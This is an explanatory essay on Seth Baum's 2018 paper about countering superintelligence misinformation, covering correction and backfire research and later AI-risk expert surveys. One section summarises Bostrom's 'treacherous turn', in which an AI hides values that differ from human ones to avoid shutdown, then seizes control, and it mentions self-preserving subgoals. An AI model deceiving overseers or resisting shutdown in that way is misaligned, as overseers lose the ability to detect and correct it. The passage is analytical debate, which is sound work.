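# Seth Baum's "Countering Superintelligence Misinformation" (2018)

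## What the paper argues

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (September 2018), by Seth Baum, examines how to stop false claims about very advanced artificial intelligence from spreading, and how to correct them once people believe them. Baum called it the first extended study of the subject. He is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American organisation that studies threats to civilisation such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI. Larks, who reviews each year's AI safety research for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, put GCRI's 2018 spending at around $140,000 and counted Baum as its only full-time researcher.

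Baum had worked on both climate change and AI. In GCRI's *October Newsletter* he wrote that researchers had studied debates over global warming in great detail but had hardly studied debates over AI, and that he was applying insights from the climate debates to AI. Most of his recommendations rely on analogy because there was almost no research on superintelligence misinformation.

The paper appeared in a special issue of *Information*, an open-access journal, on whether the "Singularity" (the idea that computers will come to exceed human intelligence) is a fallacy or an opportunity. The guest editors, the physicist Robert Logan and the communication scholar Adriana Braga, opened the issue with an essay arguing that the premise is false, and they invited replies for and against. Logan and Braga (2020) collected the issue as a book, *AI and the Singularity*. Their editorial reproduces a list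 of advice for non-experts, which ends by telling them they can stop worrying about "superintelligence".

### Two classes of false claim

Baum defines superintelligence as AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often see as a step toward superintelligence, is AI that can reason about many kinds of subject. Misinformation is any false or inaccurate information, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Baum thinks errors about superintelligence could be unusually harmful, because people with wrong ideas might build a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe, or decline to build one that would have prevented some other catastrophe.

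Baum divides misinformation about superintelligence into claims that are already clearly false and claims that are still disputed but will later turn out to be false.

Baum's main example of a clearly false claim comes from Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote, "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI." His reasons were that such a project would be commercially dubious and that "the concept is barely coherent". Baum counters with his own working paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), which identified 45 projects, one of them at Harvard. They also included DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, and OpenAI, then a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges.

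Some entries in the survey are debatable. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, did not describe itself as AGI work, but Baum included it because specialists treat brain simulation as a branch of the field. Still, DeepMind and OpenAI said that they were working on AGI, which is enough to refute the claim that there were no AGI projects. The total was also probably too low, because Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum later found many projects that the first survey had missed (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*).

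Pinker's claim that AGI is "barely coherent" is harder to refute by counting projects. A few paragraphs earlier, he had described AGI as having "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", whereas Baum's AGI only has to reason across many domains, so they are partly talking about different things. Baum points to a journal and a professional society devoted to AGI, which proves that people study the concept but not that it is coherent. His clearest example is therefore clear only on whether the projects existed.

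Baum treats disputed claims separately. One example is the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers cannot be conscious and so cannot be motivated to destroy humanity. Others reply that what matters is what a machine can do to the world. Baum lists Logan, one of the editors of the special issue, on Searle's side. Another example is a disagreement between Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads projects to build AGI. Both take superintelligence seriously.

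Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", which Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) break into three stages in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. At first the AI is too limited for the difference between its values and human values to matter, and it behaves well. At an intermediate level it realises that its values differ, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they noticed, and that it can pretend to share human values. Once it is strong enough to take control, it stops pretending. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in safety tests is weak evidence of safety.

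Goertzel doubts the middle stage. He argues that keeping up a web of lies is complicated, and that an AI still below human level would probably do something objectionable before it had learned that people would object and how to hide it. Its makers would then see the fault and fix it. Goertzel had no name for this view, so Baum and his co-authors called it the "sordid stumble". A developer who expects a sordid stumble when a treacherous turn is what would actually happen will badly misjudge the risk of their own system.

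Baum says that only one of these views can be correct for a given AI system, and that the other "would qualify as misinformation". By this definition, every open argument about superintelligence contains misinformation on one side or the other, and nobody can yet say which. An editor or regulator who accepts the definition learns nothing from it, while each side gains a damaging word to use about its opponents. Baum also grants that some AI systems might make a treacherous turn and others a sordid stumble. In that case, Bostrom and Goertzel have each overgeneralised, and neither is simply wrong.

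An undecided person can still use a method from the 2017 paper to give weight to both views, without calling either one misinformation. Baum and colleagues treat the probability of catastrophe as the product of six separate probabilities. They set three of these to one and let Bostrom and Goertzel differ over the rest: whether people fail to contain the AI, whether they fail to give it safe goals, and whether it fails to develop safe goals by itself. In the simplest case, an observer who gives weight *w* to Bostrom's figure *b* for one of these, and the remaining weight to Goertzel's figure *g*, uses *wb* + (1 − *w*)*g*. Baum and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative. Larks complained that the procedure only gives observers their own opinion back. That seems right about the final number, but the breakdown does show which disagreement matters for a given decision, such as how tightly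 to confine an AI during development.

### How neutral is Baum?

Baum says the paper "strives to be largely neutral" about which claims are true and does not aim to settle the open debates. He backs this up by looking at motives on both sides. Sceptical AI researchers may want to protect their field, which has lost funding before when inflated predictions failed. Among believers, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI researcher, has written that his main goal since about age 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. Others are drawn to the subject by a fascination with radically different futures or a deep concern about extreme catastrophes, and they stand to lose something if superintelligence turns out to be impossible or harmless. Those concerned about catastrophes would include the staff and donors of Baum's own institute.

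The paper leans against sceptics in places. The false claim it keeps returning to is a sceptic's, from an article that had listed GCRI among the institutes that rich technologists "bankrolled" to discover new threats. Baum relies for Pinker's motives on Émile Torres, a critic of Pinker who also commented on a draft of the paper. Torres proposed that Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it threatens his story of human progress, and Baum suggests that warnings about the "no projects" claim might include an explanation of this kind. Yet a month earlier Baum had written that, to his knowledge, Pinker's motivations were not documented. Not everyone accepts that Torres was exposing errors. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True in reply to a later article by Torres, attributed the quarrel over AI to "differences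 of opinion".

### The companion paper

The remark about Pinker's undocumented motives comes from "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", which Baum published in the same special issue in August 2018 and which Logan and Braga also reprint. He says the earlier paper lays out the problem that the later one tries to solve. He defines politicised scepticism as doubt that people voice in public for some purpose other than understanding the question better. Its opposite is intellectual scepticism, which scholarship depends on, though he admits that one remark can be both.

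The paper's precedent is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, promoted the idea that the science was unresolved and that governments therefore should not regulate tobacco. It aimed this message at officials and the public more than at scientists. Other industries and opponents of regulation later did the same over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals.

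In 2018 Baum found only hints of this in AI. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the argument was civil. When Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, quoted someone comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, he apologised in a postscript. But Baum expected that politicised scepticism, if it came, would work even better for superintelligence than it had for other issues, for four reasons:

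- The experts best placed to settle the question are the ones who would build the technology. It is as if tobacco growers' agronomists had studied whether smoking causes cancer.
- Mainstream computer science already has many sceptics with no industry money behind them, and they are persuasive for that reason.
- The uncertainty is unusually hard to remove. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, while nobody can safely test a technology whose mere existence might be catastrophic.
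- Some of the companies involved, such as Facebook and Google, also run the channels through which the public gets its information.

These are good reasons to think that companies could sway opinion, but weaker reasons to think they would sway it towards doubt. A company that wanted to exaggerate the danger, or the promise, would have the same insiders, uncertainty and platforms. Only the existing supply of sceptics is a reason to expect scepticism in particular, and Baum's own survey weakens even that reason, since it found only two of 45 AGI projects dismissive of the risks. He replies that a corporation can profess doubt while its scientists do not, as happened at ExxonMobil over climate change.

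### Audiences and strategies

Baum lists the people worth reaching in rough order of importance. He starts with the groups that might build superintelligence, followed by the companies, universities, funders and governments that support or regulate them. "Thought leaders" are next, including safety researchers, other AI scientists, public intellectuals and celebrities. He puts the general public last because private companies were driving the technology and the public's role was unclear. He declines to make the ranking formal because the right audience for any one person depends on whom they have a real chance of influencing.

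He has five proposals for preventing misinformation:

- Educate prominent voices before they make up their minds, as climate scientists have done with television weather forecasters.
- Create reputational costs for people who spread false claims.
- Mobilise against institutions that spread them, above all AI companies, through customers and employees.
- Steer journalists towards questions that really are open, such as how governments should regulate AI.
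- Establish legal requirements, on the model of the American court ruling that tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public.

And four for correcting it:

- Build expert consensus, then tell people that it exists.
- Address people's motives for believing a false claim, for instance by affirming their sense of self-worth before giving them unwelcome information.
- Inoculate people by warning them about a false claim, and why it is false, before they meet it.
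- Explain at length what is false, what is true and why, in what psychologists call a refutational text.

Reputational costs, legal requirements, inoculation and refutational text all require someone to know already which claim is false, which limits these strategies to cases like Pinker's. For that case, Baum suggests the slogan "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", but he warns that public criticism can damage relations with people building the technology, and that professional contrarians enjoy it. He expects little from the law, partly because the tobacco case took a decade and followed several decades of deception.

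For open disputes, the remaining strategies are mostly building consensus and addressing people's motives. Baum's advice on motives is even-handed at first. He suggests praising AI researchers' achievements before explaining why superintelligence may be possible, or agreeing that catastrophic risks matter before explaining why this one may be small. He then proposes that conference slots, journal space and funding could go to people who accept that superintelligence is possible, so that the belief stops harming careers. He notes that this assumes the belief is correct. If it is not, the policy would reward researchers for holding a false belief, and it would also damage the consensus he hopes to build, because outsiders could no longer tell whether experts agreed because of the evidence or the rewards. How far experts agree is an empirical question, and in 2018 Baum found "rather little consensus".

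Baum puts preventing misinformation ahead of correcting it because people go on reasoning from a claim after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. By prevention he means stopping speakers from spreading misinformation, so he counts inoculation, which is given to listeners before they hear a false claim, as a form of correction.

There is more evidence on correcting misinformation than on preventing it. Psychologists have tested corrections in the laboratory for decades, but prevention depends on institutions and circumstances, and Baum could cite only a couple of studies of it. His institute's summary, GCRI's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, says that the paper "had to be a bit more creative" on prevention. The difficulty of correction makes prevention more valuable if prevention works, but it gives no reason to think that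 any of these five proposals will work.

### Larks's review

In the 2018 review, Larks was fairly kind to both papers, calling the material on correcting misinformation "generally quite sophisticated" and the danger of self-interested scepticism plausible. Larks's objections were brief but good. Virtually all the bad actors in the papers are right-wing groups, and neither paper discusses regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator to shape the rules in its favour. Larks also doubted that AI safety responds well to popular or state pressure.

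On the first point Larks is largely right. The villains in the paper are tobacco and fossil fuel companies, free-market ideologues and a conservative opponent of two Democratic health plans. That may simply reflect the historical cases available. But Baum also advises people to keep superintelligence out of partisan politics, and a reader on the right could reasonably think he didn't follow his own advice.

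Larks's doubt about pressure reflects a wider view that useful policy on technical subjects needs the agreement of leading researchers, and that campaigning for regulation tends to turn them against it. Baum is closer to this view than the objection suggests. He puts developers at the top of his list and the public at the bottom, and he too discounts the law. The objection applies most to his proposals that rely on customers and employees to push companies. His only AI precedent for these is the staff protest against Project Maven, Google's work on military AI.

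The companion paper partly addresses regulatory capture. Baum writes there that AI companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental good deeds, and that some observers already suspected AI technologists of this. He also foresees a company promoting its own safety while casting doubt on its rivals'. But the companies he describes all want less regulation, and neither paper discusses a company that welcomes strict rules because it can afford them and its competitors cannot. In the later paper, Baum is fairly relaxed about self-serving concern because a company exaggerating its own good works would at least be spreading an accurate message about superintelligence. However, a warning inflated for commercial reasons is misinformation by his own definition, and neither paper offers much help in spotting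 one.

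## Experiments on preventing and correcting false beliefs

### The warehouse fire

Baum puts prevention ahead of correction largely because of experiments about a fictional warehouse fire. A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow published the first in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, later adapted their materials. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert gave 61 students 13 short messages about the fire. Most of the students learned from the fifth message that a closet near a short circuit held oil paint and gas cylinders. Some of these students learned from the eleventh that it had held neither. After a ten-minute distraction, all the students answered questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

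The correction made little difference. Students who had read it gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, compared with 3.88 for students who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of those who had read the correction could recall it. Baum writes that people would acknowledge that the chemicals were absent but then "cite them as the cause of the fire", which slightly overstates the result. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the students, including those who never saw a correction, named the paint and gas. The false information appeared mainly in answers to the indirect questions.

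Johnson and Seifert argue that readers keep relying on the paint and gas because these materials account for the toxic fumes and explosions in the story. A correction saying the closet was empty leaves those events unexplained. Readers who then have to explain an explosion search their memory for a possible cause, and the gas cylinders are still the best candidate. A simpler possibility is that people repeat whatever they have recently read. Johnson and Seifert tested this by having another group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered the shop, but they averaged only 1.13 answers involving such materials.

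If the explanation is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause. In a second experiment with 81 students, some read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

| What the students read | Inferences based on the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| A correction: the closet was empty | 4.14 | 3.71 |
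| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no paint or gas in the story | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare denial closed about 8% of the gap in inferences between the first group and the last, while the denial with an alternative cause closed about 77%. Direct mentions hardly changed, so even a good alternative does not erase the memory. Baum describes how the false cause persists but leaves out the arson experiment, which is more useful to anyone writing a correction.

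Later results are less uniform. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran a version of the fire story online with 78 people and found that a plain correction reduced references to the paint and gas. They could not tell whether adding the arson explanation helped further. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments that found mixed evidence on whether retracted claims about a man, such as one that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, still affected readers' impressions of him. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA), meta-analyses generally find that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. Baum is right that misinformation usually has some effect even after a correction,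 but his description of it as "very difficult to remove" is more accurate for bare denials than for corrections in general.

### The backfire effect

Baum also warns that a correction can strengthen the false belief. He advises people to "generally avoid" messages of the form "X is false", especially when the audience is not paying much attention. He cites *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005), which found that repeatedly labelling a consumer claim as false helped older adults at first, but three days later made them more likely to remember the claim as true. The claim had stayed familiar while their memory of the label faded.

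This experiment does not show that corrections backfire. It compared repeated labels with single ones and, as Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) point out in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, had no baseline group, so it can't show whether the corrections left people worse off than no correction would have. The only clear demonstration of a backfire they could find was an unpublished study of a flu vaccine leaflet, and another team found that the same leaflet reduced misconceptions.

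Ecker and colleagues then tested almost exactly the message Baum warns against. They showed people obscure claims marked with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, without explanation. A week later, these people held no stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims or the corrections. Results varied somewhat in the three experiments, which had 1,718 participants in all, but the evidence as a whole went against backfire. One experiment put participants under extra mental load as they read, a condition similar to that of the busy experts Baum worries about. An earlier study by Briony Swire and colleagues included elderly participants and delays of up to three weeks, and belief in the false claims always stayed below its starting level.

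The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler also reported a backfire effect in 2010, when conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. In a second experiment they found this only among conservatives who rated Iraq as the country's most important problem. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire. According to their breakdown, quoted in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly shifted beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

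The findings of backfire may come partly from poor measurement. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, found backfire in 37% of the cases where researchers measured belief with a single question, but in only 8% of those where they used several. Answers to a single question are noisy. Someone who happens to report unusually low belief before a correction will tend to give an answer closer to their usual one afterwards, and this rise in reported belief looks like backfire.

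Baum could have known some of this. Wood and Porter's draft is dated about eight months before he submitted his paper, and Absolutely Maybe's *Debunking advice debunked* (2017) had already criticised what was still the standard guidance. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook Part 2* advised communicators ideally not to mention the myth at all. Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the psychologists behind that advice, reported on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World in 2017 that two new studies had not found the effect, but he thought it premature to call the advice wrong. He and Nyhan commented on drafts of Baum's paper.

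Lewandowsky has since changed his position. In *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which he led, he and 21 co-authors, including Cook, Seifert, Reifler, Wood and Porter, agree that fear of backfire is no reason to hold back a correction. Nyhan (2024) directs readers to his own article, "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions". Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce another reported case of backfire.

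Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people and found no backfire effect immediately or after a week. They found some mixed evidence of one when they deliberately chose stories that made readers sceptical of the correction. This exception may matter for AI, because a company that denies a rumour about its own AI system might well meet that kind of scepticism.

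Baum's reason for avoiding "X is false" has not held up, but part of his advice still applies for another reason. Lewandowsky and colleagues also advise against relying on a bare denial, because it is weak. They recommend stating the false claim once, directly before the correction, since people update their beliefs more readily when they see both together. Someone who took Baum's advice to mean never naming the false claim would lose that benefit.

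### Inoculation and refutational text

Baum cites a 2010 meta-analysis for the view that inoculation works better than giving people the correct information. Some inoculations target a technique instead of a claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to create the appearance of a scientific debate. The participants then became more resistant to the same tactic in an argument about climate change.

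Recent tests have had mixed results. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation reduces the continued influence effect. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which an advance warning did not significantly reduce people's reliance on false information written by AI. In the second, which had about 620 participants, a later correction reduced that reliance, both alone and combined with the warning. The evidence that the warning had no effect was weak. The warning also tried to discredit the source, whereas Baum wants to explain why a particular claim is false, so the result is only partial evidence against his approach.

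Inoculation, which many researchers now call prebunking, can also have side effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes a trial of short videos about manipulative techniques. Some viewers became worse at recognising honest content as non-manipulative, some lost confidence in their ability to detect manipulation, and some became more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were typically small and depended on the context.

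The evidence for refutational text is stronger. Baum relies on a 1993 meta-analysis of science teaching, which found refutational text the most effective way to overcome students' misconceptions. In a typical experiment, described in *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, researchers survey people on a set of myths, give them a text with evidence against some of those myths, and then repeat the survey, often with a later follow-up. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, refutations work better than simple retractions and appear to work better than up-front warnings, and long refutations appear to work better than short ones. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* cites a recent meta-analysis that also favours refutational messages for scientific misconceptions.

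Using refutational text is probably the best-supported recommendation in Baum's paper. He thought it suited experts and classrooms better than television or social media, because it demands attention. That seems right for long refutations, but one-sentence refutations can help too, and the APA statement cites fact-checks that worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The main drawback is that the benefit fades. Lewandowsky and colleagues say this happens even with detailed refutations, and they tell communicators to expect to repeat them.

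### Motivated reasoning and self-affirmation

Some people resist a correction because accepting it would threaten something they value. Baum expects this motivated reasoning to be strong for superintelligence, which challenges the belief that humans are in control and could make people feel that machines will soon supersede them. He proposes self-affirmation as a remedy, citing a 2007 study by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues. People who recalled ways they had lived up to their own values became more open to information that would otherwise have threatened their self-worth. Baum does not report the size of the effect.

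Cohen's participants affirmed themselves, whereas Baum would have a speaker affirm AI researchers by praising their work. Researchers may hear the praise as flattery, and it draws attention to the professional identity that discussing superintelligence will then threaten. The APA statement cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral, which suggests that kind words alone add little.

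Motives may affect what people do after a correction more than whether they accept it. Wood and Porter's participants mostly accepted facts that were awkward for their side. But Lewandowsky and colleagues report that Americans say they will keep voting for a politician they favour even after learning that most of the politician's statements are false. By analogy, an AI developer might accept a correction about a system's risks and keep building it.

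### Changing what speakers say

All of these experiments concern listeners, but Baum's preventive strategies are aimed at speakers, and he cites one randomised experiment on them. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) sent letters to a random selection of American state legislators, warning that their reputations and electoral prospects could suffer if PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, caught them making false statements. Baum reports that the legislators who received letters were significantly less likely to make such statements, but he does not give the size of the effect.

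Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than an anecdote. But state legislators face voters, and PolitiFact already existed to check them, so the result may not apply to other groups. Baum suggests that similar systems could cover other public figures, or even professional discussion among scientists. Someone would have to build those systems, and they could only check claims whose answers are already known.

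Baum's other evidence is weaker. The Pro-Truth Pledge, promoted by Gleb Tsipursky and colleagues, commits people to avoid spreading misinformation and to ask others to retract it. Baum says early evaluations give it "at least anecdotal support". People choose whether to sign, so those who do may already have been more careful with facts.

Baum also draws on Nyhan's 2010 study of Betsy McCaughey, who made false claims about two American health reforms. She won a National Magazine Award in the 1990s but was heavily criticized in the 2000s, and Baum thinks the criticism probably reduced the spread of her second claim, that the government would set up "death panels". The title of Nyhan's article, "Why the 'death panel' myth wouldn't die", suggests that the claim persisted anyway. Nyhan concluded that critics should make lying more damaging to the liar, because correcting misperceptions is "simply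 too difficult". He wrote this in the same year he published the backfire result, and later work has made correction look less hopeless.

Correction now looks safer than Baum thought, and fairly effective when it comes with an explanation. This weakens his case for putting prevention first. He called his preventive ideas more speculative than his corrective ones, so that case rested mainly on the difficulty of correction. The evidence for the kind of prevention he proposed is still one field experiment and some anecdotes. Lewandowsky and colleagues still recommend pre-empting misinformation where possible, but they mean inoculation, which Baum counts as correction.

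The case for prevention is still reasonable, because repeating a claim without a correction reliably makes it seem truer, and one prominent speaker can reach more people than any correction will. Briefing such a person before they speak is worthwhile when it is easy to do. But the experiments do not justify ranking prevention above a detailed correction as a general rule.

### A worked example

Baum's own candidate for inoculation is the claim that there are no projects to build AGI. For a reader in 2018, an inoculation might run:

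> DeepMind and OpenAI both say they are working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). You may still hear that nobody is trying to build it, usually because it makes no commercial sense. That doesn't follow, because people can pursue a project even if it is unwise.

A refutational text for someone who already believes the claim needs more detail. This one follows the order that Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend, which is the fact, the myth, the fallacy behind it and the fact again:

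> Dozens of groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about many kinds of subject. A 2017 survey found 45 projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It is easy to believe that no such projects exist, because most AI researchers work on systems for a narrow range of tasks, and someone can know the field well but rarely come across AGI. Some argue that nobody can be working on AGI because it would be a bad investment or a confused goal, but people often work on things that others consider hopeless. Alchemists, for example, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. The existence of AGI projects doesn't show that any of them will succeed.

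Like arson in the fire story, the remark about narrow systems gives readers an alternative explanation, in this case for why an intelligent person might have made the claim. Baum would consider adding something about Pinker's motives. This might well make the text more persuasive, because Lewandowsky and colleagues say that corrections work best when people suspect the source or intent of the misinformation. But without evidence of those motives, the text would be making another unsupported claim while correcting Pinker's.

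### Facts and forecasts

The AGI example is easy because the projects either existed or did not. Nearly all the experiments also use claims with a definite answer. The experimenters wrote the warehouse story so that the closet was empty, and they could count a correction as a success when it moved people towards that answer.

Nobody knows whether Bostrom's treacherous turn or Goertzel's sordid stumble is right. A good writer on either side could produce a refutational text that argues clearly against the other side's view and explains why people fall for it. Both texts would probably change readers' minds. An experiment could measure how much each text changed readers' beliefs, but not which one brought them closer to the truth.

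Inoculating people against misleading techniques may avoid this problem, because they can learn to spot a fake expert without knowing who is right about superintelligence. However, the European video trial suggests that this training can also make people suspicious of honest arguments. That harm is greater in an open dispute, where both sides may be arguing in good faith, than on a settled question like whether smoking causes cancer.

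The participants also differ greatly from Baum's most important audience. Most were students or online workers who read about something they had little stake in, and researchers followed them for a few weeks at most. AI developers have often spent years forming a view about AI's risks, and may have their careers and a lot of money at stake.

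## Surveys of experts and tests of messages about AI risk

Three of Baum's proposals rest on evidence from the climate debate: educating prominent voices, building and publicising expert consensus, and steering journalists away from false balance. Researchers have since surveyed AI experts and tested messages about AI on the public. Few of them were responding to Baum, but their results give a rough test of whether the climate methods also work for AI.

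### Educating prominent voices

Baum's model for educating prominent voices is the training of television weather forecasters in climate science. Many people get most of their environmental science from forecasters, whose expertise is in weather rather than climate, and meteorologists have tended to be more sceptical about global warming than other earth scientists. Several programmes therefore trained forecasters in the hope that they would pass on what they learned. Baum does not say whether the training worked. He thinks most AI researchers are in a similar position, because they build systems for narrow tasks but people ask them about AGI.

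A small survey supports part of this comparison. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or recognized only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives that figure as the share who "had heard of" it.

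Respondents who knew less about safety concepts were also less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers may explain some of this correlation, because they know these terms from their work and were much more worried than everyone else. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

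Field then tested whether a short text would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy on technological dangers; a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It gives little reason to think that a brief passage will change an expert's mind, and it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a proper course.

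In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer lesson. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

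That change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges, some of them 20 points wide, and the median moved from one range to the next. 61% of people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change came mostly from people new to the subject. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

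Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not follow up with the audience later. The audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Still, the pattern fits Baum's advice to reach people before they have made up their minds. It fits Field's explanation less well, because before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than those who knew less.

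The weather forecasters were learning established science. An AI researcher can understand instrumental convergence and still think it is wrong, so teaching the concept is useful but may not make anyone's beliefs more accurate. Baum's model works better for facts like the existence of AGI projects.

### How far experts agree

Baum concedes that scientific consensus has not stopped misinformation about global warming. But people who reject the science tend to think that scientists disagree, and he cites studies in which telling people about the consensus increased belief in the science and support for cutting emissions across the political spectrum. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, a figure associated with a 2013 literature review by John Cook and colleagues. For superintelligence, Baum wants experts to reach a consensus first,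 through ordinary research and discussion.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract says 78%). However, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But presenting the 77% as the share of experts who think catastrophe is likely would be misleading. It also may not be close to the share of all AI researchers who would agree with the statement, because the response rate was only about 10% and people interested in safety had more reason to reply.

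In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 AI researchers about the future of the field. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Neither figure represents a shared expert view, and the gap between them suggests that experts disagree considerably.

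Discussion doesn't seem to remove these differences. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. When each expert named three top concerns for the next five years, 26.8% chose AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was some agreement, but not much.

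The experts agreed more about who should act than about the level of danger. For most of the risks, they reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. A communicator looking for a consensus to publicise might do better to cite this agreement than any estimate of danger.

The danger estimates are also easy to misquote. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. But Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and both are far less severe than human extinction. Someone who quoted the 10% in an argument about superintelligence would create the sort of misinformation that Baum wanted to prevent.

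Governments have also set up bodies to assess the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. The report describes the evidence and does not recommend policies. It reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to write annual assessments of AI.

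These projects are close to what Baum had in mind, but so far the International AI Safety Report has documented disagreement more than it has resolved it. The report is still useful for countering misinformation, because a journalist can check it when someone claims that all serious scientists fear superintelligence, or that none do.

### What an expert figure does to a reader

Grace and Young, of AI Impacts, polled about 570 Americans in 2024 on arguments that AI is dangerous. They asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument and asked again. The main round had about 500 participants and eleven arguments, including a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates.

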